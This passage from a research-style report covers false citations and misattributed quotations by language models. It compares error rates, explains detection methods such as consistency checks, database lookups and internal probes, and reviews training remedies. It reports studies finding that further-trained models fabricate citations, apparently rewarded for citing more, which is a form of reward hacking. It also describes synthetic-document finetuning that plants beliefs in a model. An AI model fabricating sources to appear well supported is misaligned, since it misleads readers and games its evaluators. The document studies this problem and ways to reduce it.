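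Yesil Science's news item introduces this result as a shift to real papers "cited for claims they never actually made". But by its own description, 77% of the errors were PubMed numbers that led to a different article from the one in the reference. A wrong number doesn't show whether the intended article supported the claim. Yesil Science also concludes that popular topics are just as prone to errors as niche ones, because the difference between topics was not statistically significant. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold (P = 0.052), so it is weak evidence that the topics were equal. Yesil Science thus changed the meaning of its source's figures, much as researchers who cited Porter and Jick changed the meaning of theirs.

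### AI search and the news

Two large studies from 2025 tested how AI systems attribute news. In March, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

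In October, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. These problems included missing sources as well as misleading or incorrect ones.

The Tow Center's test involves finding the source of a given passage, so it is closer to the tests of quotation attribution than to a check of whether a source supports a claim. The broadcasters' study comes closer to measuring quotation errors, but it also counts answers that cite nothing, which don't credit anyone with a false claim.

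### Why the rates can't be ranked

The studies behind GPT-4o's 30% and the 16.9% for medical authors counted different things, so the two figures don't show that the model is nearly twice as bad.

| Source of the figure | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Quotation in a medical text | The cited work doesn't bear out the claim | 16.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with search | Statement in an answer | No source in the answer supports it | About 30% |
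| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with search | Whole answer | At least one unsupported statement | Nearly half |
| Yesil Science, on three newer models | Reference in a review | A problem with the reference, usually a wrong PubMed number | 11.5–29.6% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Whole answer about the news | A serious sourcing problem | 31% |

Wu and colleagues counted every medical statement, including those for which the model cited no source, whereas the studies of medical authors looked only at claims with a citation. This makes the model look worse. But Wu and colleagues also accepted support from any source in the answer, even if the model had cited a different one for that statement, which makes the model look better.

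Scores for whole answers are even less comparable. Suppose a medical article contains 50 quotations and each has an 8% chance of a major error. If the errors are independent, the chance that the article has no major errors is 0.92⁵⁰, or less than 2%. Nearly every such article would fail the test that GPT-4o passed about half the time.

The share of claims counted as unsupported depends as much on the standard of support as on the unit. *Claim-Level Transparency Analysis of LLM-Generated Diagnostic Reports* found that 2.7% of the claims in reports by several recent models were unsupported. Another 30.2% were biologically reasonable but had no fully verified chain of evidence, so 32.9% were not fully supported. These claims were about test results, not published papers, but anyone studying citations must also decide whether to count plausible but not fully verified claims as unsupported.

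In a fair comparison, the same judges would assess cited claims from both people and models without knowing who wrote them, and would use the medical studies' definitions of major and minor errors.

### Failing with the document at hand

A scholar who never opened a paper can misquote it because they don't know what it contains. A model with retrieval has text to work from, but it may be the wrong text. In one evaluation, 18 medical experts assessed how GPT-4o and a small Llama model answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Retrieval lowered the factual accuracy of the answers by up to 6 percentage points, and answers that cited irrelevant passages tended to be less accurate.

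A model in this position resembles an author who writes a sentence from what they already believe, then searches for something to cite and takes a result that looks right. A search tool may also give the model only a short extract from a page, much as an author might rely on an abstract, a practice Baethge and Jergas advise against.

Some failures must happen even when the model has the right passage, since a model can shorten a conclusion and lose a qualification just as a person can. The test by Wu and colleagues can't show how often this happens. It compares the finished answer with the cited pages, so an unsupported statement looks the same whether the model misread a good page or never had one. To tell these cases apart, you could give a model the full text of Wickström and Bendix and ask it to write a sentence about the Hawthorne effect citing them. If it still cited them as support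 for the effect, the cause could not be lack of access to the text.

A model can also report a retrieved document faithfully and still repeat an error in it. If a model retrieved *The opioid epidemic* and wrote that four of Porter and Jick's patients became addicted after leaving hospital, a checker that compared the sentence with that review would mark it as supported. Finding the mistake would require checking Porter and Jick's original letter.

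## How to detect false attribution

When people copy an error from one another, the same error recurs, so dozens of papers that cite page 118 in place of page 1181 are evidence of copying. One language model gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which is evidence that it was guessing, because models often give a different answer each time they invent one.

Anyone checking an attribution has to consider where an error would have come from. Treating agreement as a sign of truth works fairly well for catching attributions a model has invented, but it fails on errors that people have copied, including those a model has learned from them.

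### Asking a model the same question again

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this check. They had each model list five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as real if a Bing search found it. By this count, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles.

The team then asked each model about its own titles in two ways. For the direct test, they asked ten times whether the paper existed and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. For the indirect test, they asked who wrote the paper in three separate sessions, then had the same model estimate how far the lists of authors overlapped. The indirect test is modeled on police interviews, in which detectives question people separately and ask open questions. One model said that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey"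 existed, but named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as its authors in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

Agrawal and colleagues measured each check by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen real reference a better score than a randomly chosen invented one. A useless check has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. For GPT-4, the indirect question had an AUC of 0.878 and the best direct question 0.887. The indirect question did better on two weaker models, and combining both kinds worked best on every model.

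The indirect check can mistake a real work for an invented one, or an invented work for a real one. A model may recognise a real title without having learned who wrote it, so the names it gives vary. It may also keep naming a likely author for a work that doesn't exist. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and credited it all three times to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title that began "Exploratory Data Analysis", it named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two of three sessions.

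With newer models, repeating a request still helps show which references are real. Naser sent each request for references to ten models three times. References that a model gave in only one of the three runs matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in at least two.

Errors that a model repeats every time are much harder to catch. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's most likely answer to a trivia or science question and drew 15 more at random. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested semantic entropy, a popular check that groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

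H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If all the answers agree, H is 0, whether they are right or wrong. Across four models, the check had an AUC of 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second range is low partly because self-consistent errors, by definition, never vary, while right answers sometimes do, so the check can rate the errors as more trustworthy than the right answers.

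In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that changed from sample to sample than smaller models did, but about as many that stayed the same. If newer models follow this pattern, comparing samples will miss a growing share of their errors.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers, 50 for each question in each run. In one set of results on very hard science questions, agreement reached about 80% in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. These questions were multiple choice, so a model had few wrong answers to choose from. A model asked for an author can name anyone, so its wrong answers can differ more. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, seldom named the same wrong user for a Reddit comment five times in a row.

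### Counting the wrong names

The ratio of distinct errors to total errors, D/T, gave a rough measure of how often people copy misprints. You can also calculate it for a model's wrong answers. For example, if you ask a model 100 times who wrote an essay and get 40 wrong answers, D/T is 1/40 (0.025) when all 40 give the same name and 35/40 (0.875) when they give 35 different names.

A high ratio is good evidence that the model is guessing, but a low one is harder to interpret. Among people, a low ratio suggests copying because each citer could have made a different mistake. The model's 100 answers all come from the same weights, and it produces each one without access to the others, so a low ratio shows only that those weights make one wrong name very likely.

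One possible reason is that the training text contains the false attribution, as it surely does for Orwell and the "rough men". Another is that the text names no author, but one famous name fits so well that the model gives it nearly all the probability. Suppose a famous name accounts for 95% of a model's wrong answers, and the rest each give a different name. Then 40 wrong answers will contain about three names on average, and D/T will be about 0.075. D/T would be just as low if the model had learned a popular error and occasionally gave other names.

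The ratio also depends on the temperature and the number of questions. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely token, so it will normally repeat one name whatever it has learned. At 0.5, the setting Tan and colleagues used, odds of 20 to 1 between two tokens become 400 to 1. Asking more questions also lowers the ratio. A model that chose evenly among 50 wrong names would give about 28 of them in 40 wrong answers, for a ratio of 0.69, but all 50 in 400 wrong answers, for a ratio of about 0.125.

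Searching the training text could show whether a model copied a wrong name from it or guessed the name, at least for models trained on open collections such as Dolma. Even if the name appears there with the work, the model might still have guessed it. A tendency to guess famous names should also cause errors for equally obscure works whose author is not given in the training text, whereas copying should not.

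When a phantom reference recurs in published papers, it helps to count the variants of each detail separately. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes finding "Education governance and datafication" cited under his name in a paper submitted to a journal he edits. That reference named him as the only author and placed the article in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. An online search turned up the same title credited to him and Nelli Piattoeva in *Education and Information Technologies* in 2022, with different page numbers.

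Someone copying a reference would normally keep the journal and pages. Here the title recurred but those details changed, which suggests that models or people came up with the title more than once. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study arguing that this phantom reference is a predictable combination of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. The title's three main words all name subjects Williamson writes about. A repeated invention is weak evidence of copying unless arbitrary details, such as an entire page range, also match.

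### When several models agree

You can also ask different models the same question. In Naser's test of ten models, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those from two models and 95.6% of those from three or more.

These figures concern whether a work exists, and they are much less informative about who wrote it. Naser scored each reference against database records as

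score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

and accepted scores of 80 or more. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80, so it passes.

Models are also more likely to agree on famous papers. The real works they cited had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while Naser puts the usual median in those fields at 50–100. Keeping only the titles that several models agreed on would probably exclude many real but obscure papers.

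Agreement among models adds little evidence that an attribution is correct, because developers train them on much of the same text. If thousands of web pages credit Orwell with the "rough men" line, ten models can learn that attribution from those pages. The papers that cited Van der Geer agreed for a similar reason, because they started from the same template.

Studies of other subjects show how similar models' errors can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors.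 The correlation is typically 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more often on wrong answers. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

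Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Of the questions to which one Qwen model consistently gave the same wrong answer, a larger Llama model consistently gave that answer to only 9.6%. Their questions were open-ended, so the two models had many more ways to be wrong. Authorship questions are also open-ended, and models will probably disagree on most invented names but agree on popular misattributions.

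Suppose two models have both learned the right author for 700 of 1,000 works and the same wrong author for 50. Their answers for the other 250 are guesses that never match. The models therefore agree on 750 works, but are wrong about 50 of them, or 6.7%. A third model trained on the same text would probably repeat those 50 errors.

Models from different developers make a better comparison. Of all the titles that GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano produced in Naser's test, 54% came from both models, while most pairs of models shared 15–25%.

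### Looking a reference up

Checking a citation against a database gives evidence that doesn't depend on what a model has learned. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends checking first whether the identifier or link works, then whether the title and authors agree, and then the remaining details. Each of these can be right when the others are wrong.

A title search catches most invented references but misses references that pair a real title with the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example from computing education in which the title and conference were real but all four listed authors were wrong. The reference also gave a starting page of 974, but no paper in those proceedings started on that page.

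If the search has found the real work, comparing its authors with those in the reference catches a false attribution. The comparison has to cover full names where possible. *CheckIfExist* (2026), which describes a checking tool of the same name, notes that models sometimes expand an author's initials into guessed first names. Comparing only surnames would miss this error.

A reference can have a correct identifier and still name the wrong authors, so checking only that the identifier works can miss a false attribution. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found a reference to Self-Refine, a 2023 paper on language models, that had the correct arXiv identifier but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title.

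This was one of 13 fabricated references that İlter found among 9,012 in 50 survey papers on language models. Nine of the 13 blended details of real works with invented ones. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of those nine. For five others, the title had changed so much that the search didn't find the real work, so there were no correct authors to compare against. İlter found the rest by reading the entries, some of which had generic authors such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa". Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, so one confirmed fabrication is a good reason to check the whole bibliography by hand.

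False alarms are a bigger problem than missed fabrications. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, of which 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had serious errors.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |
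| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |

Nearly a third of the references in this sample were bad, yet about half or more of each tool's flags were false. The share of false flags would be far higher in ordinary papers, which contain fewer bad references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025 were invented, or 39 in 10,000. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch about 38 of those 39 and also flag some 5,000 sound references. The test used only three documents, so the actual false-alarm rate could be quite different, but most flags would still be wrong unless it were very low.

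Many false alarms start when software reads a PDF. İlter's first version of the study, from January 2026, reported that 17% of references in the same 50 papers led nowhere. The software had lost spaces in the text and joined identifiers to the words after them, which broke real identifiers, and it had treated pieces of tables as references. Of the 939 references it counted as phantoms, a later automatic check confirmed 652 as real, and none turned out to be fabricated. When İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files instead, the fabrication rate fell to 0.14%. One person made the final judgements, with help from Claude, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

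İlter notes that databases often lack theses, technical reports and workshop papers. Old books and non-English works can also be hard to find, so a tool might well flag Hlava's 1887 paper in Czech. Automatic checks in *Testing Our Foundations* left 464 suspicious references, and people could confirm only 30 of them as fabricated. A failed search is therefore a reason for someone to look further, and *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* advises against rejecting a reference automatically.

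Adding a model to the search may help. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) reports a pilot on about 200 references, perhaps 30 of them invented. Exact lookup caught about 65% of the invented references, and a looser search caught about 75%. When a small model then compared each reference with the closest records, about 80% of the references it flagged were invented. These figures are rough because the pilot included so few invented references.

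Another option is to replace the model's reference with a database record instead of checking it. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers. With web search alone, it produced a perfect record for 28.2% of them. It sometimes replaced unfamiliar names with more common ones, changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad, for example. When the model only chose the paper and a program copied the record from a database, 82.7% were perfect and none had corrupted details. But 15.7% were records of the wrong paper, and checking their details would not reveal the error because each record correctly describes a real paper.

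### Phantoms that a search will find

Looking up a reference works badly when the reference is a phantom that people have copied often enough for it to enter a database. For example, a search for the Williamson and Piattoeva phantom leads to a Google Scholar entry, which a person or program may take as confirmation that the paper exists.

Checkers can catch phantom references, which cite papers that don't exist, by requiring a record that leads to the document itself, such as a publisher's page or the journal's table of contents. Tay says that Scopus and Web of Science let users search references that weren't matched to a paper, but through separate features. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to leave these references out, but they may attach a phantom reference to a real paper with a similar title if their matching is too loose.

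Databases can also list the wrong authors. İlter found a 2023 *Nature* feature on generative AI credited to "Jo, A." instead of its two writers. The name resembles the credit for the feature's illustrator, Pawel Jońca, so the software that collected the record probably mistook him for the author. A tool that checked the reference against the same record would find no mismatch.

### Reading a model's internal state

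Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for signs of error while the model writes a name. They train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the output is wrong. The familiar-name features in Gemma and Claude suggest that such signs exist.

For *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), Chen, Quan and colleagues collected 108,000 references from nine models and checked every detail against OpenAlex. The models got authors wrong more often than any other detail. When asked for 15 references at once, no model got the authors right in more than 14% of them.

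The team then fed references back into one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, and recorded its internal state at each token of the title, authors, year, journal and identifier. They trained a separate probe for each detail, and the probes had AUCs of 0.81–0.92 on topics not seen in training. But a probe trained on one detail performed near chance on another (AUCs of 0.46–0.59), so checking authors requires a probe trained on authors.

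These probes may partly detect what wrong references look like, rather than whether the model knows the answer. Naser trained a classifier only on features of the references' text, such as the number of authors and the length of the title, and it reached an AUC of 0.876. Invented references had fewer authors, and only 5% used "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. Chen's author probe also had an AUC of at least 0.89 at every layer, or processing stage, including the earliest, where the model has done little more than encode the words. Testing the probe on real and invented references with equally common names and equally long author lists would help separate the two explanations.

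Probes are also worse at detecting self-consistent errors, which a model always repeats. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, its AUC was 0.86–0.92 for varying errors and 0.69–0.79 for self-consistent ones. Adding a probe of a second model's internal state as it processed the same answer raised the AUC for self-consistent errors to 0.79–0.88. This fits their finding that two models seldom share these errors. The second probe may help less with popular misattributions, which both models could have learned, but nobody appears to have tested this.

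### Tracing a quotation to its earliest dated source

The useful evidence about a popular misquotation is the date of each appearance. Asking models or counting web pages mostly measures how popular the error is. Garson O'Toole's research into the line credited to Chekhov shows the method. You search old books and newspapers for a distinctive part of the saying, without the famous name, and arrange the results by date. Then you look for when the words first appeared and when the name first appeared beside them.

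A long gap between a person's death and the first text that credits them is a warning sign. Orwell died in 1950, and the "rough men" sentence first appeared in 1993. Mark Twain had been dead for 34 years when Bennett Cerf credited him with the joke about New England weather. One early source can outweigh thousands of later ones, because the later ones may all come from a single mistake.

The method seldom proves that someone never said something, because an earlier text may exist that nobody has found, and a person may have said something decades before anyone printed it. Wording also changes as people repeat a saying, so searches need several short phrases. A search for "Day-to-day living wears you out" would not have found "everyday living that's rough". The last step is to read the earliest source in full, because a search result may not show whether the writer was quoting, summarising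 or joking.

A model can help with the searching if it has access to dated archives, but without retrieval it is poorly suited to the task.

### Which check catches which error

| Error | Repeated questions to one model | Agreement between models | Database lookup | Internal probe | Tracing or reading the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misprint | Only if the model has learned the correct detail | Same limit | Yes, if the tool compares that detail | Sometimes | Yes |
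| Wrong author, generated by a model | Usually, unless one name dominates | Usually, unless one name dominates | Yes, if the tool finds the work and compares authors | Often | Yes |
| Wrong author, inherited | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, unless the record has the same error | Untested | Yes |
| Phantom reference, in one paper | Often | Often | Usually, with many false alarms | Often | Yes |
| Phantom reference, widely copied | Unreliable | Unreliable | Only if the record must lead to a document | Untested | Yes |
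| Popular misquotation | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Untested | Usually |
| Quotation error | No | No | No | Untested | Yes, by reading the cited passage |

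## Training models not to attribute falsely

Developers can check a model's attributions after it writes them, but they can also train it to write fewer false ones. The right training depends on the error. A penalty for wrong answers can discourage a model from guessing who wrote an obscure essay. It will do little to stop a model from crediting Orwell with the "rough men" quotation, because a model that has learned this popular error will name him with confidence.

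The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot may encourage it to fabricate citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in versions trained only to predict text and 56.7% in versions with further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained versions but not in the plain text predictors. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

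Rewards for well-sourced answers could have caused this. Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about which works existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A human rater who doesn't look references up might also favor these answers. But Naboulsi didn't vary the reward during training, so the study can't show that the reward was the cause. The further-trained models may instead be better at following an instruction to cite.

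### A score that makes guessing costly

Since ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing, one remedy is to change the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their earlier paper, propose penalties that depend on a threshold t, the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

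q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives 2, which is a misprint.) A model that is 30% sure of an author's name would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average by giving it. Without the penalty, it would score +0.3.

The penalty also reverses the ranking of the two models in the earlier example. The model that answered 60 questions correctly and abstained on 40 still scores 60. The model that guessed got 64 right and 36 wrong, so its score falls from 64 to −44.

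Kalai and colleagues showed how accuracy scores can discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to four models from late 2025, then repeated the test with a consistency check, in which each model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Right minus wrong | Right minus wrong with check |
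|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For GPT-5, these figures imply that the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions, but accuracy reflects only the loss of the right answers.

### Telling a model the threshold

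Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. The four models they tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each would still have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models seem to abstain because they are given the option, regardless of the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. When forced to answer, the models were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so they must have abstained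 on many questions they could have answered correctly.

The models may fail partly because they can't judge how likely they are to be right. To rule this out, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was right and asked whether to give it. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar result in larger models, which gave informative estimates of their confidence but failed to abstain as the stated penalties rose.

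An ordinary program can decide whether to withhold an answer, instead of leaving that to the model. Moon had each model estimate how likely its answer was to be right, adjusted the estimates using questions with known answers, and had a program withhold answers whose estimates fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never produces more answers. But when Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the model the option to abstain. Estimates adjusted on general trivia may therefore be unreliable for questions about who wrote obscure papers.

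### Rewarding abstention during training

Developers can also build a penalty for wrong answers into reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers, as ordinary accuracy scores do, improved accuracy but eliminated abstention.

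A fixed penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain too often. Many reinforcement learning methods have a model respond to the same question several times and reinforce the responses that score above the group's average. Early in training, when most attempts are wrong, abstaining usually scores higher than answering. Once the model abstains every time, all its responses earn the same reward, so it stops learning. *KARL* calls this the "abstention trap".

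In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions cut a small Qwen model's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model abstained on 41% of questions and answered 48.7% correctly. It had answered at most 67.5% correctly before, so the reward removed about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and up to 19 right ones. With the same reward, a small Granite model abstained on every question.

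Reinforcement learning alone failed on open-ended questions because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to have much effect. Questions about authorship are usually open-ended too, so a developer would probably have to fine-tune the model on examples of abstaining before using reinforcement learning.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a better trade-off on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes who wrote particular books. Accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so most of its answers were still wrong, while its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% of its original value. If the model originally attempted every question, its wrong answers fell from about 78 per 100 questions to about 30, and it lost no more than three or four right ones.

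### One model for many thresholds

A lawyer checking a citation needs a higher confidence threshold than someone trying to remember the name of a novel. Training a separate model for each use would be expensive, but early attempts to train one model for all thresholds failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a common step in reinforcement learning. After subtracting the group's average reward, the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

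Suppose a model is asked a question eight times, and it gives a wrong name four times and abstains four times. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answers an adjusted score of −1 and the abstentions +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted scores are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the difference between the small penalty and the large one.

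He and colleagues removed the division, which gives scores of ±0.5 and ±4.5 in this example. But the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, and very large penalties make training unstable. They therefore multiplied all the rewards by

(1 − t)^b

and raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. This shrinks the largest penalties without changing when answering pays, because it scales every reward for a given threshold equally.

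As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights trained this way abstained more often, with its abstention rate rising from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model lost little knowledge in training. With a threshold of 0, which calls for an answer every time, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

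These averages include mathematics and science, where a model can often tell whether it has solved a problem. Questions about obscure authors are less like mathematics than like the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, which are short and ask for hard-to-recall facts. On that benchmark, the smaller model's accuracy fell short of the thresholds by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after ordinary training. Its penalised score improved because it answered fewer questions, but most of its answers were still wrong, so it hadn't learned to pick out the few facts it knew.

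### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Teaching the model the missing authors, another obvious remedy for guessing, can make it invent more. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested which facts a model could already state correctly, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of these known facts and unknown ones. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more errors it made on other questions.

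A likely explanation is that each example teaches a habit as well as a fact. When the model has nothing stored that supports the answer, fine-tuning still rewards it for producing a specific name. Stopping the training early and replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" both reduced the damage.

A second study from 2024, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* by Kang and colleagues, supports this explanation. A model's answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. The model guessed if those answers were confident guesses and expressed uncertainty if they did.

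A bibliography compiled by experts could therefore be harmful training material. It would contain many correct references that the model had never learned, and training on them would reward the model for naming authors it didn't know. The right training answer also depends on the model. Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall less-cited papers, so a small model may need to decline a reference that a large model should supply. Developers would have to test each model before deciding which of its training answers should be "I don't know".

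### Tying facts to documents

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) tried to give a model a record of its sources, which ordinary training doesn't provide. They attached an identifier to each training document so that the model learned the identifier along with the facts. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and give the identifier of a supporting document.

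In experiments with invented biographies, the model could cite the right documents without becoming much worse at predicting text. However, the method depended on training with varied versions of the documents. Otherwise, the model could learn a document's identifier as the ending of one text without connecting it to each fact in the document.

Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to real documents in *CitePretrain*, using Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers as well as new documents. They restated each fact in many forms and trained the model to go from document to fact and from fact to document. This raised citation precision by up to 30.2% compared with just adding an identifier to each document. Results were still improving when the added text reached 16 times the length of the original. Doing this for everything a large model reads would take a great deal of computation.

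This training addresses lost sources, but a model can retain its source and still name the wrong author. If it learned the "rough men" line from a page that credits Orwell, the best it can do is cite that page. The attribution would still be false, but an accurate citation would give readers a place to start tracing the quotation.

The model also predicts the identifier like any other text, so it can produce the wrong one. A program could check that the identifier exists, but not that the document contains the claim.

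### Correcting the training text

Inherited errors come from the training text, so developers could try to correct it, but the number of copies makes this difficult. Suppose 1,000 pages credit Orwell with the "rough men" line and 100 credit Richard Grenier. A model that learned these proportions would name Orwell 91% of the time, or every time if it always gave the most likely answer. Developers would have to remove 900 of the false pages, or add 900 correct ones, just to make the two names equally likely.

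They would also need to know that the attribution is false. Deleting every page that credits Orwell with the line would remove some pages that explain the mistake. A filter that keeps pages from respected publications would keep George Will's column, which credits Orwell with the line.

A correction may even strengthen the error. A page that denies that Orwell wrote a line still puts his name next to the words, and next-token training can strengthen that connection despite the denial. Kassner and Schütze found in 2020 that BERT and similar models often completed "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with the same word, which suggests that a denial can have little effect on a model's predictions. Today's models handle denials in a prompt much better, but that doesn't show they learn equally well from denials in their training text.

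A safer correction would name the true source beside the words, as in "Richard Grenier wrote in 1993 that people sleep peacefully in their beds". Repeating the correction in many forms should also help. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), Wang and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models on generated documents that treated a false claim as true. The models came to accept most of these claims, except the least plausible. The same method could presumably replace a popular misattribution with the correct attribution, although the study tested other kinds of claims.

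An experiment could compare the two kinds of correction by training one copy of a model on pages that only deny the false attribution, another on pages that only name the true author, and a third on pages that do both. Asking each copy who wrote the line would show whether denials help. Researchers could also ask each copy to continue an essay that quotes the line without naming an author, since a model may answer a direct question correctly and still write "Orwell" in passing.

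### Corrections without facts

Two experiments from 2023 tried to make models more truthful without changing their weights. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with the attention heads of LLaMA models, the components that carry out attention. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the heads whose probes did best. While the model wrote, they shifted each selected head's output x towards the pattern for true answers:

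x_new = x + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction that separates true from false, σ is how much the output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. This method, called steering, raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on the benchmark of popular falsehoods that includes misquotations.

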